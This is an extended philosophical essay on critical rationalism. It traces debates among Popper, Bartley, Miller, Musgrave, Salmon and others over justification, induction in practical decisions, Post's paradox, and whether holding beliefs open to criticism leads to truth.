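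The neighbour can now ask why anyone should accept the principle. Musgrave answers that it has itself best survived critical scrutiny, so adopting it is reasonable by its own standard. He admits that meeting one's own standard is easy. "It is reasonable to believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave" also does so, because he wrote it in a paper. So do a grandmother's instruction to believe whatever she says and a pope's solemn declaration that his solemn declarations are matters of faith. Musgrave accepts the circularity because he thinks every theory of reasonable belief must be defended either by its own standard or by another, and using another would contradict the theory's claim about which standard is basic.

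Miller objects that critical rationalists gave up comprehensive rationalism to escape a predicament like this one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Musgrave's principle meets its own standard and comprehensive rationalism failed to meet its own. But this test is not severe if the grandmother's principle also passes it. Sepetyi thinks it would be more honest for a critical rationalist to say that she accepts the principle because it seems reasonable to her, and that she has no further justification for it.

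Musgrave can do better by looking for other ways the two principles might fail. If the grandmother says the lorry comes only on Mondays, and her grandson sees it on a Friday, her principle requires him to believe something false. A critic of Musgrave's principle could look for a subject in which the ideas that best survived criticism regularly turned out to be wrong. Observation alone would not settle the matter because, as Sepetyi points out, a principle about what is reasonable implies no predictions. The critic would also have to assume that a good principle does not regularly lead people into error. Musgrave can hardly object to that assumption, since he says he would give up his method if someone showed it to be unreliable.

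So his principle is open to criticism, although the fact that it meets its own standard counts for almost nothing. His demand that every reasonable act of belief have a justification is a bigger problem for him. Sepetyi argues that this demand revives the regress Bartley had tried to end, now among the statements people use as criticism.

### Miller on doing without reasons

Miller would not make even Musgrave's concession. In their obituary *David Miller*, Parusniková and Taliga (2025) contrast him with Lakatos, Musgrave and Agassi, who all tried to moderate Popper's opposition to induction. Parusniková recalls that when she first visited Miller, she believed scientists need some good reasons for choosing a theory, and that she found his curt rejection of this belief more intimidating than Popper's own criticism.

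Havlík lists three theses that Miller defended separately:

- Good reasons do not exist, for any claim or any action.
- They would be useless even if people could have them.
- People can think and act rationally without them, though not without arguments.

Miller rejects negative reasons along with positive ones. A critic who finds a false consequence of a claim has shown that the claim is false, and Miller thinks this leaves no reasons to weigh. According to him, it is rational either to adopt a claim or not to, and irrational only to keep it after it has failed to withstand serious criticism. Anna may therefore adopt the neighbour's claim or not, provided she drops it if somebody shows her what is wrong with it.

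Musgrave compared Miller's position to squaring the circle, because Miller wants to defend reason while denying that there are good reasons for anything. Havlík makes the complaint more precise by arguing that someone who let nothing count for or against her options would choose at random, and that it would be strange to call this deciding. He does not accuse Miller of recommending random choice, since Miller wants arguments to influence decisions, but he thinks an argument that influences a decision serves as a reason.

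The disagreement is partly about words. If the neighbour tells Anna that tomorrow is a public holiday, most people would say he has given her a reason to leave the bins in. Miller can instead say that her earlier belief conflicts with something she has just accepted. The difference matters when she has to choose which claim to give up.

She cannot choose by logic alone, just as the student with the thermometer could not use logic alone to work out which premise to blame. Sepetyi adds that valid arguments are easy to make, because anyone can argue validly for any claim by using the claim itself as the premise. A useful argument also needs true premises, and people usually disagree because each side thinks the other's position has false consequences. Someone still has to judge which of the conflicting claims is weaker.

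Suppose an engineer loads a steel bar that should hold 100 tonnes, and it snaps at 60. She can reject the accepted figure for the strength of steel or suppose that the bar was flawed. If she rejects the figure, she will struggle to explain why so many bridges are still standing. Flawed bars are not unusual, so she will naturally suspect the bar. Sepetyi thinks that Miller's words for such steps, "decision" and "conjecture", leave out this weighing.

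Miller can answer that weighing her reasons explains only how she came to suspect the bar, and that what matters is whether she then examines it under a microscope. Sepetyi gives her little help with the weighing. He says that good reasons are those good enough for the purpose at hand, and that recognising them is finally a matter of personal judgement, which an outsider might find hard to tell from a guess.

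Miller's answer is a good account of inquiry, because an engineer who guesses wrong about the bar can find out tomorrow and try again. It is much less satisfactory for someone who must act before finding out. Miller himself notes that false conjectures mostly do little harm because people can eliminate them, while some practical mistakes are irreversible.

### From past tests to the next case

In a paper of 1981, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon asked how Popper could account for what he called rational prediction. People consult scientists to find out what will happen as well as to understand what has happened, and Salmon thought that critical rationalists could not explain why they should. His objection amounts to a dilemma:

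1. A theory's corroboration is a report of how it has performed in past tests.
2. Someone who has to act needs to know about a case that nobody has tested yet.
3. If the report has no bearing on that case, she has no reason to prefer the predictions of a well-tested theory to those of any other unrefuted theory.
4. If it does have a bearing, she has drawn a conclusion about the future from the past, and that is induction.

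Salmon wanted to know how to choose between a theory and an unrefuted rival. Deducing predictions doesn't answer his question, because scientists can do so just as validly from either one.

In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper argued that nobody should rely on any theory, but that people who have to choose should choose the best-tested one. He said that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion, and the best-tested theory is the one that has done best in that discussion. He may be right about what rational people do, but he has not explained why choosing the theory that did best in a discussion of past tests should help an engineer build a bridge that will stand.

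Lakatos thought that Popper could answer only by accepting a little induction. In a 1974 essay he pleaded for "a whiff of inductivism", by which he meant a principle linking corroboration with closeness to the truth. Scientists could hold this principle as a conjecture, without proving it. But without the principle, he argued, science is a game whose rules have no known connection with learning about the world. Popper conceded in reply that there might be a whiff of inductivism in his assumption that reality is in some respects similar to what science tells us.

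A critical rationalist cannot reject Lakatos's principle merely because it lacks support, since he thinks all principles do. But he can ask whether the principle would help anyone decide.

### Two bridges

Suppose the engineer has to order a bridge's hangers, the vertical rods that hold up its deck. Each hanger will have a cross-section of 8,000 square millimetres and carry 1,000 kilonewtons, the weight of about 100 tonnes. That is a stress of 1,000,000 / 8,000 = 125 newtons per square millimetre, or 125 megapascals (MPa). She can choose steel or a certain plastic. In every test so far, the steel has given way at 250 MPa and the plastic at 50 MPa.

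According to the standard theory, the two materials will keep these strengths. According to a rival, the midnight theory, they will exchange them at midnight tonight. The two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has measured so far, but opposite predictions about which bridge will stand. Philosophers have worried about such rivals since Nelson Goodman introduced them in the 1940s and 1950s.

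| Hangers | Stress | If the standard theory is true | If the midnight theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 125 MPa | Strength 250 MPa: the bridge stands | Strength 50 MPa: the bridge falls |
| Plastic | 125 MPa | Strength 50 MPa: the bridge falls | Strength 250 MPa: the bridge stands |

No engineer would hesitate to order steel. If she had doubts, waiting until morning to test another bar might not remove them all, because the bridge has to last a century and somebody can always propose a theory in which the exchange happens the night after her last test.

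Popper would tell her to go by the better-tested theory. But it is not obvious which of them that is. Every test of the standard theory was equally a test of the midnight theory, because the same results would have refuted both. Nobody has tested the midnight theory where it departs from the standard one, but for the same reason nobody has tested the standard theory there either. Popper's formula for corroboration does not separate them. When a hypothesis H entails the evidence E, it reduces to

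C(H, E) = [1 − P(E)] / [1 − P(H) + P(E)]

and since Popper gives every universal law a probability of zero, both theories get the same value.

Popper would also object that the midnight theory does not explain why the materials should change, or why they should do so tonight, and that it lacks the simple, unifying idea he wanted new theories to start from. These are fair criticisms of it as an explanation, but they bear on the bridge only if unexplained changes of this kind are rare, and the engineer cannot deduce that from past measurements. Lakatos's principle linking corroboration to truth does not help her either, because it favours neither theory if both are equally corroborated. Lakatos would also need the principle that materials do not suddenly change their behaviour without a cause, which assumes much more than the "whiff" of induction he proposed.

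Musgrave would tell the engineer that it is reasonable to believe the standard theory if it has best survived criticism. Perception and testimony do not favour it over its rival, so other kinds of criticism must show that it has survived better. Sepetyi says that critical discussion always involves considerations such as economy, common sense and a sense of plausibility. If Musgrave accepts these, the engineer can reasonably believe that the steel bridge will stand, and she may feel no need for anything more. But she would lose interest in being reasonable if he added that reasonable beliefs are no more likely than others to be true.

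Bayesians cannot choose between the two theories by the evidence alone. Both theories gave every past result a probability of 1, so testing has not changed the ratio between the theories' own probabilities. A Bayesian engineer orders steel because she considered the midnight theory absurd from the start, an opinion her calculations can at least include as a prior probability.

### Criticising proposals instead of theories

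Miller thinks that Salmon and Lakatos posed the problem wrongly, and he partly blames Popper, who treated the choice of an action as if it were a choice between theories. According to Miller, people propose actions and use their theories to criticise the proposals, rather than acting on the basis of theories.

The history of technology gives him some support. Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, argues that theoretical science saves engineers from trying many things that would not have worked, but does not supply them with solutions. Lens grinders and instrument makers made most of the improvements to the telescope without help from optical theory. Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine, though he had neither the education nor the inclination to study the vacuum on which it depended. Ernest Rutherford, who proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting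 power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933.

The Rutherford case should also make Miller cautious. If scientists help mainly by ruling proposals out, their mistakes can lead engineers to abandon proposals that would work. Rutherford wrongly dismissed such a proposal, and so did Lord Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh, two leading contributors to fluid mechanics who did not believe in aeroplanes. Miller can reply that none of them had validly deduced from an established theory that the machine was impossible. But engineers then need some way to tell a scientist's deductions from his hunches.

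The engineer's problem looks simpler when she applies this method. Someone proposes plastic hangers. From the standard theory and the stress of 125 MPa, she deduces that they will break, so she rejects the proposal. She then tries the same criticism on the steel hangers, and they survive. She uses the theory itself in this reasoning, but not the premise that it has a good record or that its record will continue. If the theory is true, the plastic bridge will fall, whether or not anybody has reason to think the theory true. She has therefore inferred nothing from a record of tests, which is the kind of inference Salmon's dilemma concerned.

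This elegant reply describes quite accurately what engineers do, but it does not exclude the midnight theory. An engineer who held that theory could use it in the same way to reject the steel bridge and order the plastic one. To object, Miller would have to say that the engineer ought not to hold the theory. Yet by Miller's own account, adopting a theory is never contrary to reason, and no observation so far has refuted this one.

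Miller could point out that most engineers already hold the standard theory. He says that a hypothesis, once accepted, remains accepted until someone rejects it, so they have no need to consider switching. This explains why they carry on as they do, but it favors whichever theory they accepted first. The same rule would require apprentices who had learned the midnight theory from their teacher to keep it until the morning.

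The engineer also cannot be impartial and use both theories to criticise her proposals, because together they rule out both bridges. Miller observes that the more unrefuted laws people have, the fewer courses of action remain open to them. She could look for a design that survives both theories, such as steel hangers with five times the cross-section. At 40,000 square millimetres, they would carry a stress of only 25 MPa, which is half the strength of steel even if the midnight theory is true. But someone could then propose that thick steel bars will turn brittle at midnight, which would also agree with all the evidence, and no design can survive criticism based on every unrefuted theory.

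The engineer therefore has to ignore some theories that nobody has refuted, and she cannot work out which ones from Miller's account of rationality, which he calls minimal and "compatible with wholesale scepticism". She could exclude the midnight theory by following his rule for scientific tests, that auxiliary assumptions should be unadventurous and, for the time being, uncontroversial. The rule is meant to make it easier to see which premise to blame when a test fails. The engineer would need a different reason to follow it, that uncontroversial assumptions are less likely to bring her bridge down, and Salmon would ask how she had learned this.

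### What Miller conceded

Miller himself said in a 2007 Oxford lecture that critical rationalists had no well-developed account of practical decisions, and he distinguished three situations they needed to handle. In the first, no proposal has survived criticism, so people can only try things and see what happens. In the second, which he calls decision under uncertainty, one proposal has survived serious criticism and nobody has properly examined the others. In the third, decision under risk, people know how often each option has succeeded.

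His example of uncertainty was choosing a headache remedy. The options were aspirin, which people have tested thoroughly, and macaroons made with mackerel and marmalade, which nobody has tried. Preferring the aspirin because it has worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction". He admitted that critical rationalists have no objection to either remedy, but suspected that what we know of biochemistry rules the macaroons out. That is the right kind of answer for him to give, and it is good enough for someone choosing a remedy. But a rival biochemical theory on which the macaroons start to cure headaches at midnight would agree with everything chemists have observed, so his answer depends on setting such rivals aside.

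For a decision under risk, Miller supposed that aspirin cures 99 per cent of headaches and macaroons cure 2 per cent, so that both have a record of success. He found it hard to say whether taking the macaroons would be irrational, because today's headache may be among the 2 per cent they cure. A treatment that always works will work today, but nothing follows about today from a 99 per cent success rate. The long run may matter to someone with frequent headaches, but many decisions are made only once.

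He tried an argument from insurance. Suppose an airline loses one suitcase in a hundred, and a passenger's suitcase is worth £500. Ignoring his own costs, an insurer can cover her against its loss for £5. He would have to charge £495 for a policy that paid her £500 if it arrived safely. With either policy she can plan as if she knew what would happen, because she will be compensated if it turns out otherwise. A prudent person buys the cheaper policy, and so plans for the outcome that has been more frequent in the past.

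The argument still depends on induction, because the insurer does. He can charge £5 only if he expects the airline to go on losing about one suitcase in a hundred. If he expected it to lose ninety-nine in a hundred from tomorrow, he would swap the two prices, and the prudent passenger would plan to arrive without her clothes. Miller himself admitted to "grave doubts" about the argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it.

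Miller no longer used the insurance argument in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014). He still denied that practical decisions raise the problem of induction, but he conceded that Popper's followers, unlike Bayesians, have no extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk. It is common sense to prefer an examined option to unexamined ones, and to prefer the option that has succeeded most often. Miller asked whether a critical rationalist can endorse these judgements. He called this "perhaps the most difficult question confronting deductivism" and said he had begun to answer it only hesitantly.

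In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, the economist Max Albert (2018) suggests a possible source for part of an answer. He doubts that following Bayesian decision theory is in people's interest. He is more sympathetic to the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies when people know the probabilities. Under this theory, they should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by weighting the value of each possible result by its probability. If a cure is worth 1 and no cure is worth 0, the aspirin has an expected value of 0.99 and the macaroons 0.02. Albert connects this theory with the interpretation of probability that Popper favoured, the propensity interpretation, on which a probability is the tendency of a physical situation to produce a certain result.

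A propensity belongs to the single case, so a critical rationalist who accepts this interpretation can conjecture that an aspirin taken now has a 0.99 tendency to cure today's headache. He can test conjectures of this kind against observed frequencies. This partly answers Miller's worry about one-off decisions. It does not help with the bridge, because the conjecture that aspirin will have the same tendency tomorrow also has a rival, on which the tendency changes at midnight.

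Miller's more modest advice for practical affairs was to proceed piecemeal and prefer proposals whose unwanted consequences people can undo. The engineer could follow it by loading the finished bridge with sandbags before she lets anyone cross, and by fitting gauges to the hangers so that she can close the bridge if they begin to stretch. These precautions would protect the public against many mistakes, including some that nobody has thought of. But she has to choose between steel and plastic hangers before she can load them.

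## Holding the critical method itself open to criticism

When the engineer rejected the plastic hangers, she assumed that people should look for faults in a proposal before they build anything. Suppose a colleague who orders his materials by horoscope asks what supports this assumption. If she replies that it has survived criticism, she relies on the assumption he is asking about. If she says she simply trusts it, he can say the same about his horoscope.

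### Popper's faith in reason

Popper put himself in her position in 1945. He had rejected comprehensive rationalism because it fails its own demand that argument or experience support every assumption. *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024) gives a Victorian example, W. K. Clifford's maxim that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford would have needed evidence for the maxim, and it is hard to imagine what that evidence could be.

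Popper's next argument also applies to his own view. Arguments and experience persuade only people who are already prepared to pay attention to them. A rationalist must therefore have adopted this attitude before any argument for it could persuade her. He concluded that she adopts it without reasoning, out of what he called "an irrational faith in reason".

Popper was probably right that people adopt a critical attitude before they can argue for it, since children learn to listen to objections long before they can defend the practice. But how someone acquired an attitude doesn't determine whether she can examine it later. Popper told people to judge a claim by its content, not its source. A woman whose parents taught her to listen to objections can ask at forty whether listening has served her well.

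Popper wanted rationalists to keep their irrational commitment to reason as small as possible, and he defended that commitment on moral grounds. He expected people who put passion above argument to end up settling their disputes by force. He did not mean this as a proof. He wrote that experimental results decide whether we accept a scientific theory, whereas we can only confront the consequences of a moral theory with our conscience. His appeal may persuade people who have no interest in the theory of knowledge, because many of them dislike violence, but it would not have persuaded the young Nazi who told him that he shot instead of arguing.

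Taliga (2026) reports in *On Comprehensively Critical Rationalism, Relativism, and Fake Criticism* that, after discussions with Bartley, Popper softened the "irrational decision" of the first edition to an act of faith that is "at least tentative". This is an unusual kind of faith, because anyone who holds it tentatively is prepared to give it up. Popper also came to endorse the principle that everything is open to criticism, including the principle itself.

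### "You too"

Bartley thought that even a small concession to faith would be disastrous, because a religious believer could use it as follows:

1. For logical reasons, everyone must make some irrational commitment.
2. The believer therefore has a right to make whatever commitment he pleases.
3. Nobody therefore has a right to criticise him for making it.

Philosophers call this the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". If it works, a rationalist can say that the believer follows a different authority from hers, but not that he is mistaken.

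Step 2 does not follow from step 1, just as the need to eat something does not make every food safe. Agassi makes a similar point about the choice of a first assumption. If people need one to make rational discussion possible, it has to be strong enough to do that, and most candidates are not. Assuming that Superman exists, for example, would not help. This is a fair answer to a believer who wants rational discussion to be possible, but some believers may not care whether it is.

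Bartley attacked step 1 instead. An irrational commitment seems unavoidable only if rationality requires justification, because the claim at the end of any chain of reasons is then unjustified and so fails the requirement. If rationality requires openness to criticism, an unjustified starting point is nothing to be ashamed of. Bartley called a person who accepts this a pancritical rationalist. Such a person holds all his positions open to criticism, including his standards and pancritical rationalism itself, and never ends an argument by appealing to faith. The believer can no longer say "you too" to him. If the believer says that he holds his own creed open to criticism in the same way, he gives up the immunity he wanted the argument to protect.

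Bartley meant pancritical rationalism as a theory about people. He thought the rationality of a statement depends on how somebody holds it and how people have examined it, not on the statement itself. He accepted that a pancritical rationalist might lose an argument about rationalism and abandon the position, just as citizens can vote to abolish their democracy.

Agassi thinks Bartley was right that Popper made a mistake in conceding an element of faith. Popper had lowered the standard of rationality from proof to a critical attitude, and faith is a concession only by the standard of proof, so he had nothing left to concede. Agassi regrets that Popper never admitted this. He also faults Bartley for not separating his sound criticism of Popper from his own theory, which people could still dispute.

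Agassi prefers to treat rationalism as a working hypothesis, which makes rational discussion easier and which people need neither prove nor believe. He adds that such a hypothesis can be very stable. For example, people who feel a duty to help others go on assuming that they can make a difference, even when the odds are poor. The engineer could describe her habit as a working hypothesis. Her colleague could describe his own the same way, and she would then have to ask him how he expects it to help with bridges.

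### Post's paradox

In 1962 Bartley claimed that people can criticise the practice of critical argument "without paradox, contradiction, or any other logical difficulty". Watkins (1969), in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*, singled out this sentence for attack. John Post, who also raised the objection that endless chains of reasons come too cheaply, later found a difficulty that Bartley took seriously enough to set out in the second edition of his book. It concerns two statements:

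(A) All positions are open to criticism.  
(B) A is open to criticism.

With its assumptions written out, the argument is this:

1. A is itself a position, so A implies B.
2. If B is false, A is therefore false too.
3. Suppose that a critic shows B to be false. By step 2, she has also shown A to be false.
4. Anyone who shows A to be false has criticised it, so A is open to criticism.
5. B states exactly this, so B is true.
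6. It follows that nobody can show B to be false, because anyone who did so would also show it to be true.
7. B is therefore not open to criticism, and A, which covers all positions, is false.

Taliga compares this to the paradox of the liar, who says that what he is now saying is false. The liar's sentence cannot consistently be either true or false, but this argument's result, that A is false and B is true, is consistent. If the argument is sound, it refutes A and so confirms that A was open to criticism. The refutation would still damage Bartley's theory, which depends on A.

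But the argument works only if "open to criticism" means that somebody can show the position to be false. Since nobody can show a true statement to be false, A would then imply that every position is false, including A itself, which no critical rationalist ever meant to claim. A critic could refute this version of A without mentioning B.

"Open to criticism" might mean only that somebody can argue against the position, well or badly. B may then be open to criticism even if nobody can show it to be false, so the argument fails at step 7. But this reading makes A trivial. Even the most carefully protected creed is open to criticism in this sense, because anyone can argue badly against anything.

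A more interesting reading is that if the position is false, somebody can show that it is. A then means that people could discover every mistake. Nobody can show B to be false on this reading either, but that no longer matters, because if B is true, there is no mistake in it to discover. But A is too optimistic. When Julius Caesar died, the number of living ravens was either odd or even. Either "It was odd" or "It was even" is false, and presumably nobody can ever show which.

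| What "open to criticism" means | What A amounts to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can show that the position is false | Every position is false | A refutes itself |
| Somebody can argue, well or badly, that it is false | People can argue against anything | A is true but excludes nothing |
| If it is false, somebody can show that it is | People can discover every mistake | A is consistent with B but almost certainly false |

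Bartley could have avoided all three results by taking his remark about people and statements more seriously. A pancritical rationalist can adopt a rule never to protect a position from criticism. A rule is neither true nor false, so Post's argument does not apply to it. She can follow the rule even in the case of the ravens, by listening to anyone who thinks he has found a way to count them. Critics can still examine whether the rule is a good one by looking at what happens to people who follow it.

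### Miller's repair and Taliga's

Miller keeps A as a statement but denies that B is a position. People can often test a theory without being able to test everything that follows from it. Newton's mechanics, for instance, implies that every event is determined in advance, and astronomers could test the mechanics but not determinism by itself. Likewise, Miller says, a rationalist who adopts A gets B as a consequence, so she does not have to adopt B separately or find a separate way of criticising it.

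He is right about Newton, but he needs to explain why B is a mere consequence of Bartley's theory. B is the assurance that made the theory an improvement on Popper's and an answer to "you too". If a rationalist may stop treating B as a position when it causes trouble, a theologian may also call an awkward doctrine a mere consequence of his faith and refuse to discuss it separately.

Taliga proposed a different repair in 2022. He pointed out that a critic who argues that B is false may be wrong, so we cannot infer from her argument that B is false. He also redefined criticism so that people can criticise a position if and only if they can derive consequences from it and check whether these conflict with values they prefer, such as truth over falsity or justice over injustice. True statements can meet this condition, and so can B. Cíntora agrees that the paradox then disappears.

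Another advantage of the new definition is that it covers rules, proposals and moral attitudes as well as statements. But nearly everything has consequences that people can compare with their values, so nearly everything is open to criticism in Taliga's sense. To distinguish rational people from irrational ones, he has to say more about how they criticise.

### A creationist with suitable values

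Cíntora tests the definition on a present-day creationist who reads Genesis as literal history. The creationist examines his belief, finds that a great deal of scientific evidence contradicts it, and invents an ad hoc hypothesis to deal with each piece. When critics object to his method, he answers that he doesn't value simplicity and doesn't mind ad hoc hypotheses. He values agreement with the biblical text above everything else. By these standards his belief has survived severe criticism, and if the standards are consistent with one another, Cíntora sees nothing more a critic could do. He says the same of a flat-earther and of the Caligula of legend, who might find the consequences of his own values attractive. On this account, only people who ignore criticism indefinitely would count as irrational.

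Taliga replied that he had defined what it means for a position to be open to criticism, not for a person to be rational. According to him, the creationist practises "fake criticism" because he invents hypotheses to save a view, whereas real criticism aims to refute one. Taliga adds that proper criticism requires the right values, including objective truth and justice, clarity, an admission that one may be wrong, and charity, which means putting an opponent's view in its strongest form before attacking it.

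This deals with the ad hoc hypotheses. A man who will accept any hypothesis that saves his belief has put nothing at risk, and Popper would have said so too. It is less clear what entitles Taliga to call his own values the right ones. He does not claim that he can justify them. He says that critics can test values against one another, and he borrows three questions from the economist Albert Hirschman:

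- Does promoting the value worsen what it was supposed to improve?
- Does it fail to achieve its aim?
- Does it endanger something else that we value?

An answer to any of these relies on other values, which people can question in turn. Taliga says this makes the criticism relational but not relativistic, because some values still do worse than others. He thinks the creationist's values do badly because they hinder the growth of knowledge, turn dogmas into idols and are wrong about the aim of human inquiry.

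The creationist could answer that his aim is faithfulness to scripture, and that Taliga has assumed the opposite. Taliga expects this reply and says that begging the question is a fault only in a justification, which he is not attempting. But a critic also begs the question if one of her premises is a value that her opponent rejects. She has shown him only that they disagree, and as Miller says of such arguments, nobody learns anything from them. Taliga also compares criticism to chess, which people cannot play without following its rules. That is true, but the rules don't bind someone who chooses to play a different game, and the creationist may be doing something other than criticism.

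A better critic would begin with what the creationist already accepts. He presumably doesn't invent hypotheses to save his opinion about where he left his car keys. If he treats evidence differently when his religion is at stake, the critic can ask him to explain why, and he cannot dismiss her standard as foreign because he already uses it elsewhere. This approach may not work against somebody who reasons in the creationist's way about everything, though such a person would have great difficulty solving everyday problems. Cíntora is right that Taliga's definition does not exclude such a person, but Bartley's answer to the believer depended only on denying that rationalists must behave in the same way.

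### Whether the position can lose

Watkins thought that Bartley had made his position unbeatable. If an objection fails, the position survives, and if one succeeds, it shows that the position is open to criticism, as Bartley said. A theory whose defenders win either way would be a poor example of openness to criticism. Watkins was also annoyed that Bartley kept calling the imagined objector an "irrationalist", and asked whether the word meant anyone who criticised Bartley.

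A position can be open to criticism and also wrong. Physicists reject a law that fails a test, even though the failure shows that the law was testable. Likewise, a sound objection to pancritical rationalism would show that the position was open to criticism, but its defenders would still have to give it up. Watkins's charge is fair only against someone who never says what a successful objection would be. Bartley said he would count himself refuted if somebody showed that critics must use some standard that nobody can criticise. Logic is the obvious candidate, but whether it must be exempt from criticism is a separate question.

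The quarrel dragged on. Watkins published "CCR: A Refutation" in 1971, and in 1987 Bartley replied with "A Refutation of the Alleged Refutation of Comprehensively Critical Rationalism". Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, declined to take sides and asked what would happen if Bartley lost. His argument has four steps:

1. A pancritical rationalist must admit that a criticism of pancritical rationalism might succeed.
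2. She must accept every criticism tentatively, which means that she remains willing to reconsider it.
3. If she accepts a successful criticism of pancritical rationalism, she gives up the critical method, and with it her willingness to reconsider that criticism.
4. If she remains willing to reconsider it, she has not given up the method, and her commitment to it was beyond criticism after all.

Hauptli concludes that either choice sets a limit to criticism. In *No dilemma for pancritical rationalism*, Rowbottom (2009) claims to find two gaps in this argument.

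Step 3 is doubtful. Someone who gives up the rule that she should hold everything open to criticism need not close her mind about everything. She may exempt a few moral convictions and keep the rest of her views open to criticism, including the argument that changed her mind. Even if she did become a complete dogmatist, that would not mean she had accepted the criticism dogmatically, because she was willing to reconsider it when she accepted it and lost that willingness afterwards. Similarly, citizens who vote to abolish their democracy have still voted democratically, although they cannot reverse the decision at the next election. Bartley promised that pancritical rationalists would hold their rationalism open to criticism for as long as they had it, and he expressly allowed that they might lose it.

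Hauptli's argument does show that some tests of a method are hard to repeat. A person who gives up critical thinking to find out whether she would be happier without it may no longer be able to judge the result. That is a reason to be cautious about the experiment, and a pancritical rationalist can act on it.

### Why anyone should be open to criticism

Antoni Diller thinks that Popper's original version was better than Bartley's. In *Pancritical rationalism* he argues that Bartley misread Popper as adopting a principle of justification and then arbitrarily exempting it from its own demand. According to Diller, Popper had made a moral decision to take other people's arguments seriously and to treat them as helpers in the search for truth. Popper called the decision irrational because it was a moral one, and Diller regards it as one of the theory's greatest strengths. Keeping to it means an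 almost daily struggle against the temptation to dismiss irritating arguments. Bartley, by contrast, saw nothing wrong with people adopting pancritical rationalism after tossing yarrow stalks, as is done when consulting the *I Ching*.

Diller is right that listening to criticism is hard work and that a moral commitment can sustain it, but we need not call that commitment irrational. Taliga also thinks that choosing critical rationalism involves morality, and he holds that a person can examine this choice like any other. If reason led somebody to torture the innocent, he says, she would be free to defy it. Bartley's appeal to yarrow stalks is also consistent with his view that how a person comes by a position does not matter if she is willing to examine it afterwards. But his theory does not explain why she should be willing.

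Darrell Rowbottom and Otávio Bueno raise this question by imagining two people who believe the same thing with equal confidence. One will never give the belief up, and the other would reconsider it if somebody criticised it. Most people would say that the second person is better off. But if openness to criticism does not make her belief any better justified, why recommend it? People who change their minds sometimes exchange a true belief for a false one, and the mistake may be fatal, so the fact that she can learn and he cannot is not a sufficient reason.

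Whether listening to critics helps depends on how often they persuade people who are right as well as people who are wrong. Suppose that 100 people have each answered a yes-or-no question, and 70 of them are right. Critics then persuade 60 per cent of those who are wrong to change sides, but only 10 per cent of those who are right. Eighteen people go from wrong to right and seven go the other way, so 81 are now right. If all 100 had been dogmatists, 70 would still be right. Now suppose that the critics instead persuade 30 per cent of those who are right. Eighteen people still improve, but 21 get worse, so only 67 end up right. That is fewer than if nobody had listened, even though the critics were twice as likely to persuade someone who was wrong as someone who was right.

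In general, let p be the proportion of people who are right at the start, a the proportion of mistaken people whom the critics persuade, and b the proportion of correct people whom they persuade. Listening increases the number of right answers only if

a × (1 − p) > b × p

When p is 0.7, a must be more than 7/3 times b. Critics have to be more discriminating when more people are right to begin with.

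Rowbottom and Bueno accept that something of this kind matters. They suggest that a critical rationalist can suppose that some procedures lead people towards the truth, without claiming to have justified this supposition, and can try to find out which procedures do. They call this justification in an externalist sense, and reliabilists would recognise it. But a dogmatist might also happen to have formed his belief by an excellent procedure. Rowbottom and Bueno say that an open-minded person is still in a better position than him in evolutionary terms, other things being equal, because she can adapt when circumstances change.

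The calculation shows why "other things being equal" is needed, since a person who adapts to every plausible salesman is flexible too. It also gives a pancritical rationalist a way to test her own rule. She can look for subjects in which people who listen to criticism end up with worse beliefs than people who do not. If she finds one, she has successfully criticized the rule.

Cíntora thinks nobody could criticise the value of argument in this way, because a critic would have to use arguments and so assume the value under attack. Cíntora concludes that the value of argument resembles a dogma, because people can neither justify it nor criticise it without going in a circle. Cíntora is right about justification but not about criticism. Miller's physicist could refute the law of thermal expansion with a thermometer that relied on the law. Similarly, researchers who follow the evidence carefully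 might discover that public debates on some question usually mislead the audience. They would have used argument to show that a certain kind of argument does harm. It is much harder to see how anyone could show that all argument does harm, since this would discredit the argument used to show it.

### Using reason to examine reason

Researchers who studied debates in this way would be judging one part of their reasoning by another. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), a popular essay on rationality, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends this as a general answer to the regress. He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because he expects the future to resemble the past, and he expects that because simple, stable regularities have usually continued. He treats whether to trust this rule, or his own brain, as an ordinary question. The brain evolved on the savannah and is bad at mathematics,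 which is a specific reason for doubt, but natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that always expected the opposite of what experience suggested.

He admits that this reasoning is circular, since he learned about natural selection with the brain he is assessing, but he sees no alternative. He distinguishes two responses to reaching a basic assumption. A person might say that she cannot justify it and will not examine it further, or she might keep examining it with all her intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption. He thinks only the first response resembles blind faith. He also finds it strange that people who admire faith accuse science of being based on faith too.

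Yudkowsky does not accept every circular justification. Suppose somebody writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. This justification is circular too, but nobody who believed it could explain how the writer learned the atom's mass without looking at one. Yudkowsky's own circular justification includes such an explanation, because it describes how creatures with brains could have learned about their surroundings.

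Bartley would have agreed with most of this. Both he and Yudkowsky leave everything open to examination, and both expect people to use whatever they currently trust to examine the rest. But Yudkowsky insists that everything needs justification, and he counts it in a principle's favour if the principle does well when people use it to examine itself. Bartley thought that nothing needs justification, so in his view passing this examination shows only that the principle has not been refuted.

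Yudkowsky's own example suggests that Bartley was nearer the truth about self-examination. He imagines minds that follow the reverse of his rule, and believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. Asked why they stick to the rule, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their own standard this is an excellent reason. Each rule judges itself by its record as follows:

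| Past record of the rule | Someone who expects the past to continue | Someone who expects it to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| It has mostly succeeded | Keeps the rule | Gives the rule up |
| It has mostly failed | Gives the rule up | Keeps the rule |

Either rule could fail when applied to itself, so each faces a real test, unlike the grandmother's instruction to believe whatever she says. But the strange minds pass their test because they have always been wrong. Passing therefore does not show that a rule is good, and someone who did not already favour one of the two could not use this test to choose between them. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this, saying that he has no argument that would persuade a philosopher who started with no assumptions and that he does not expect to see one soon.

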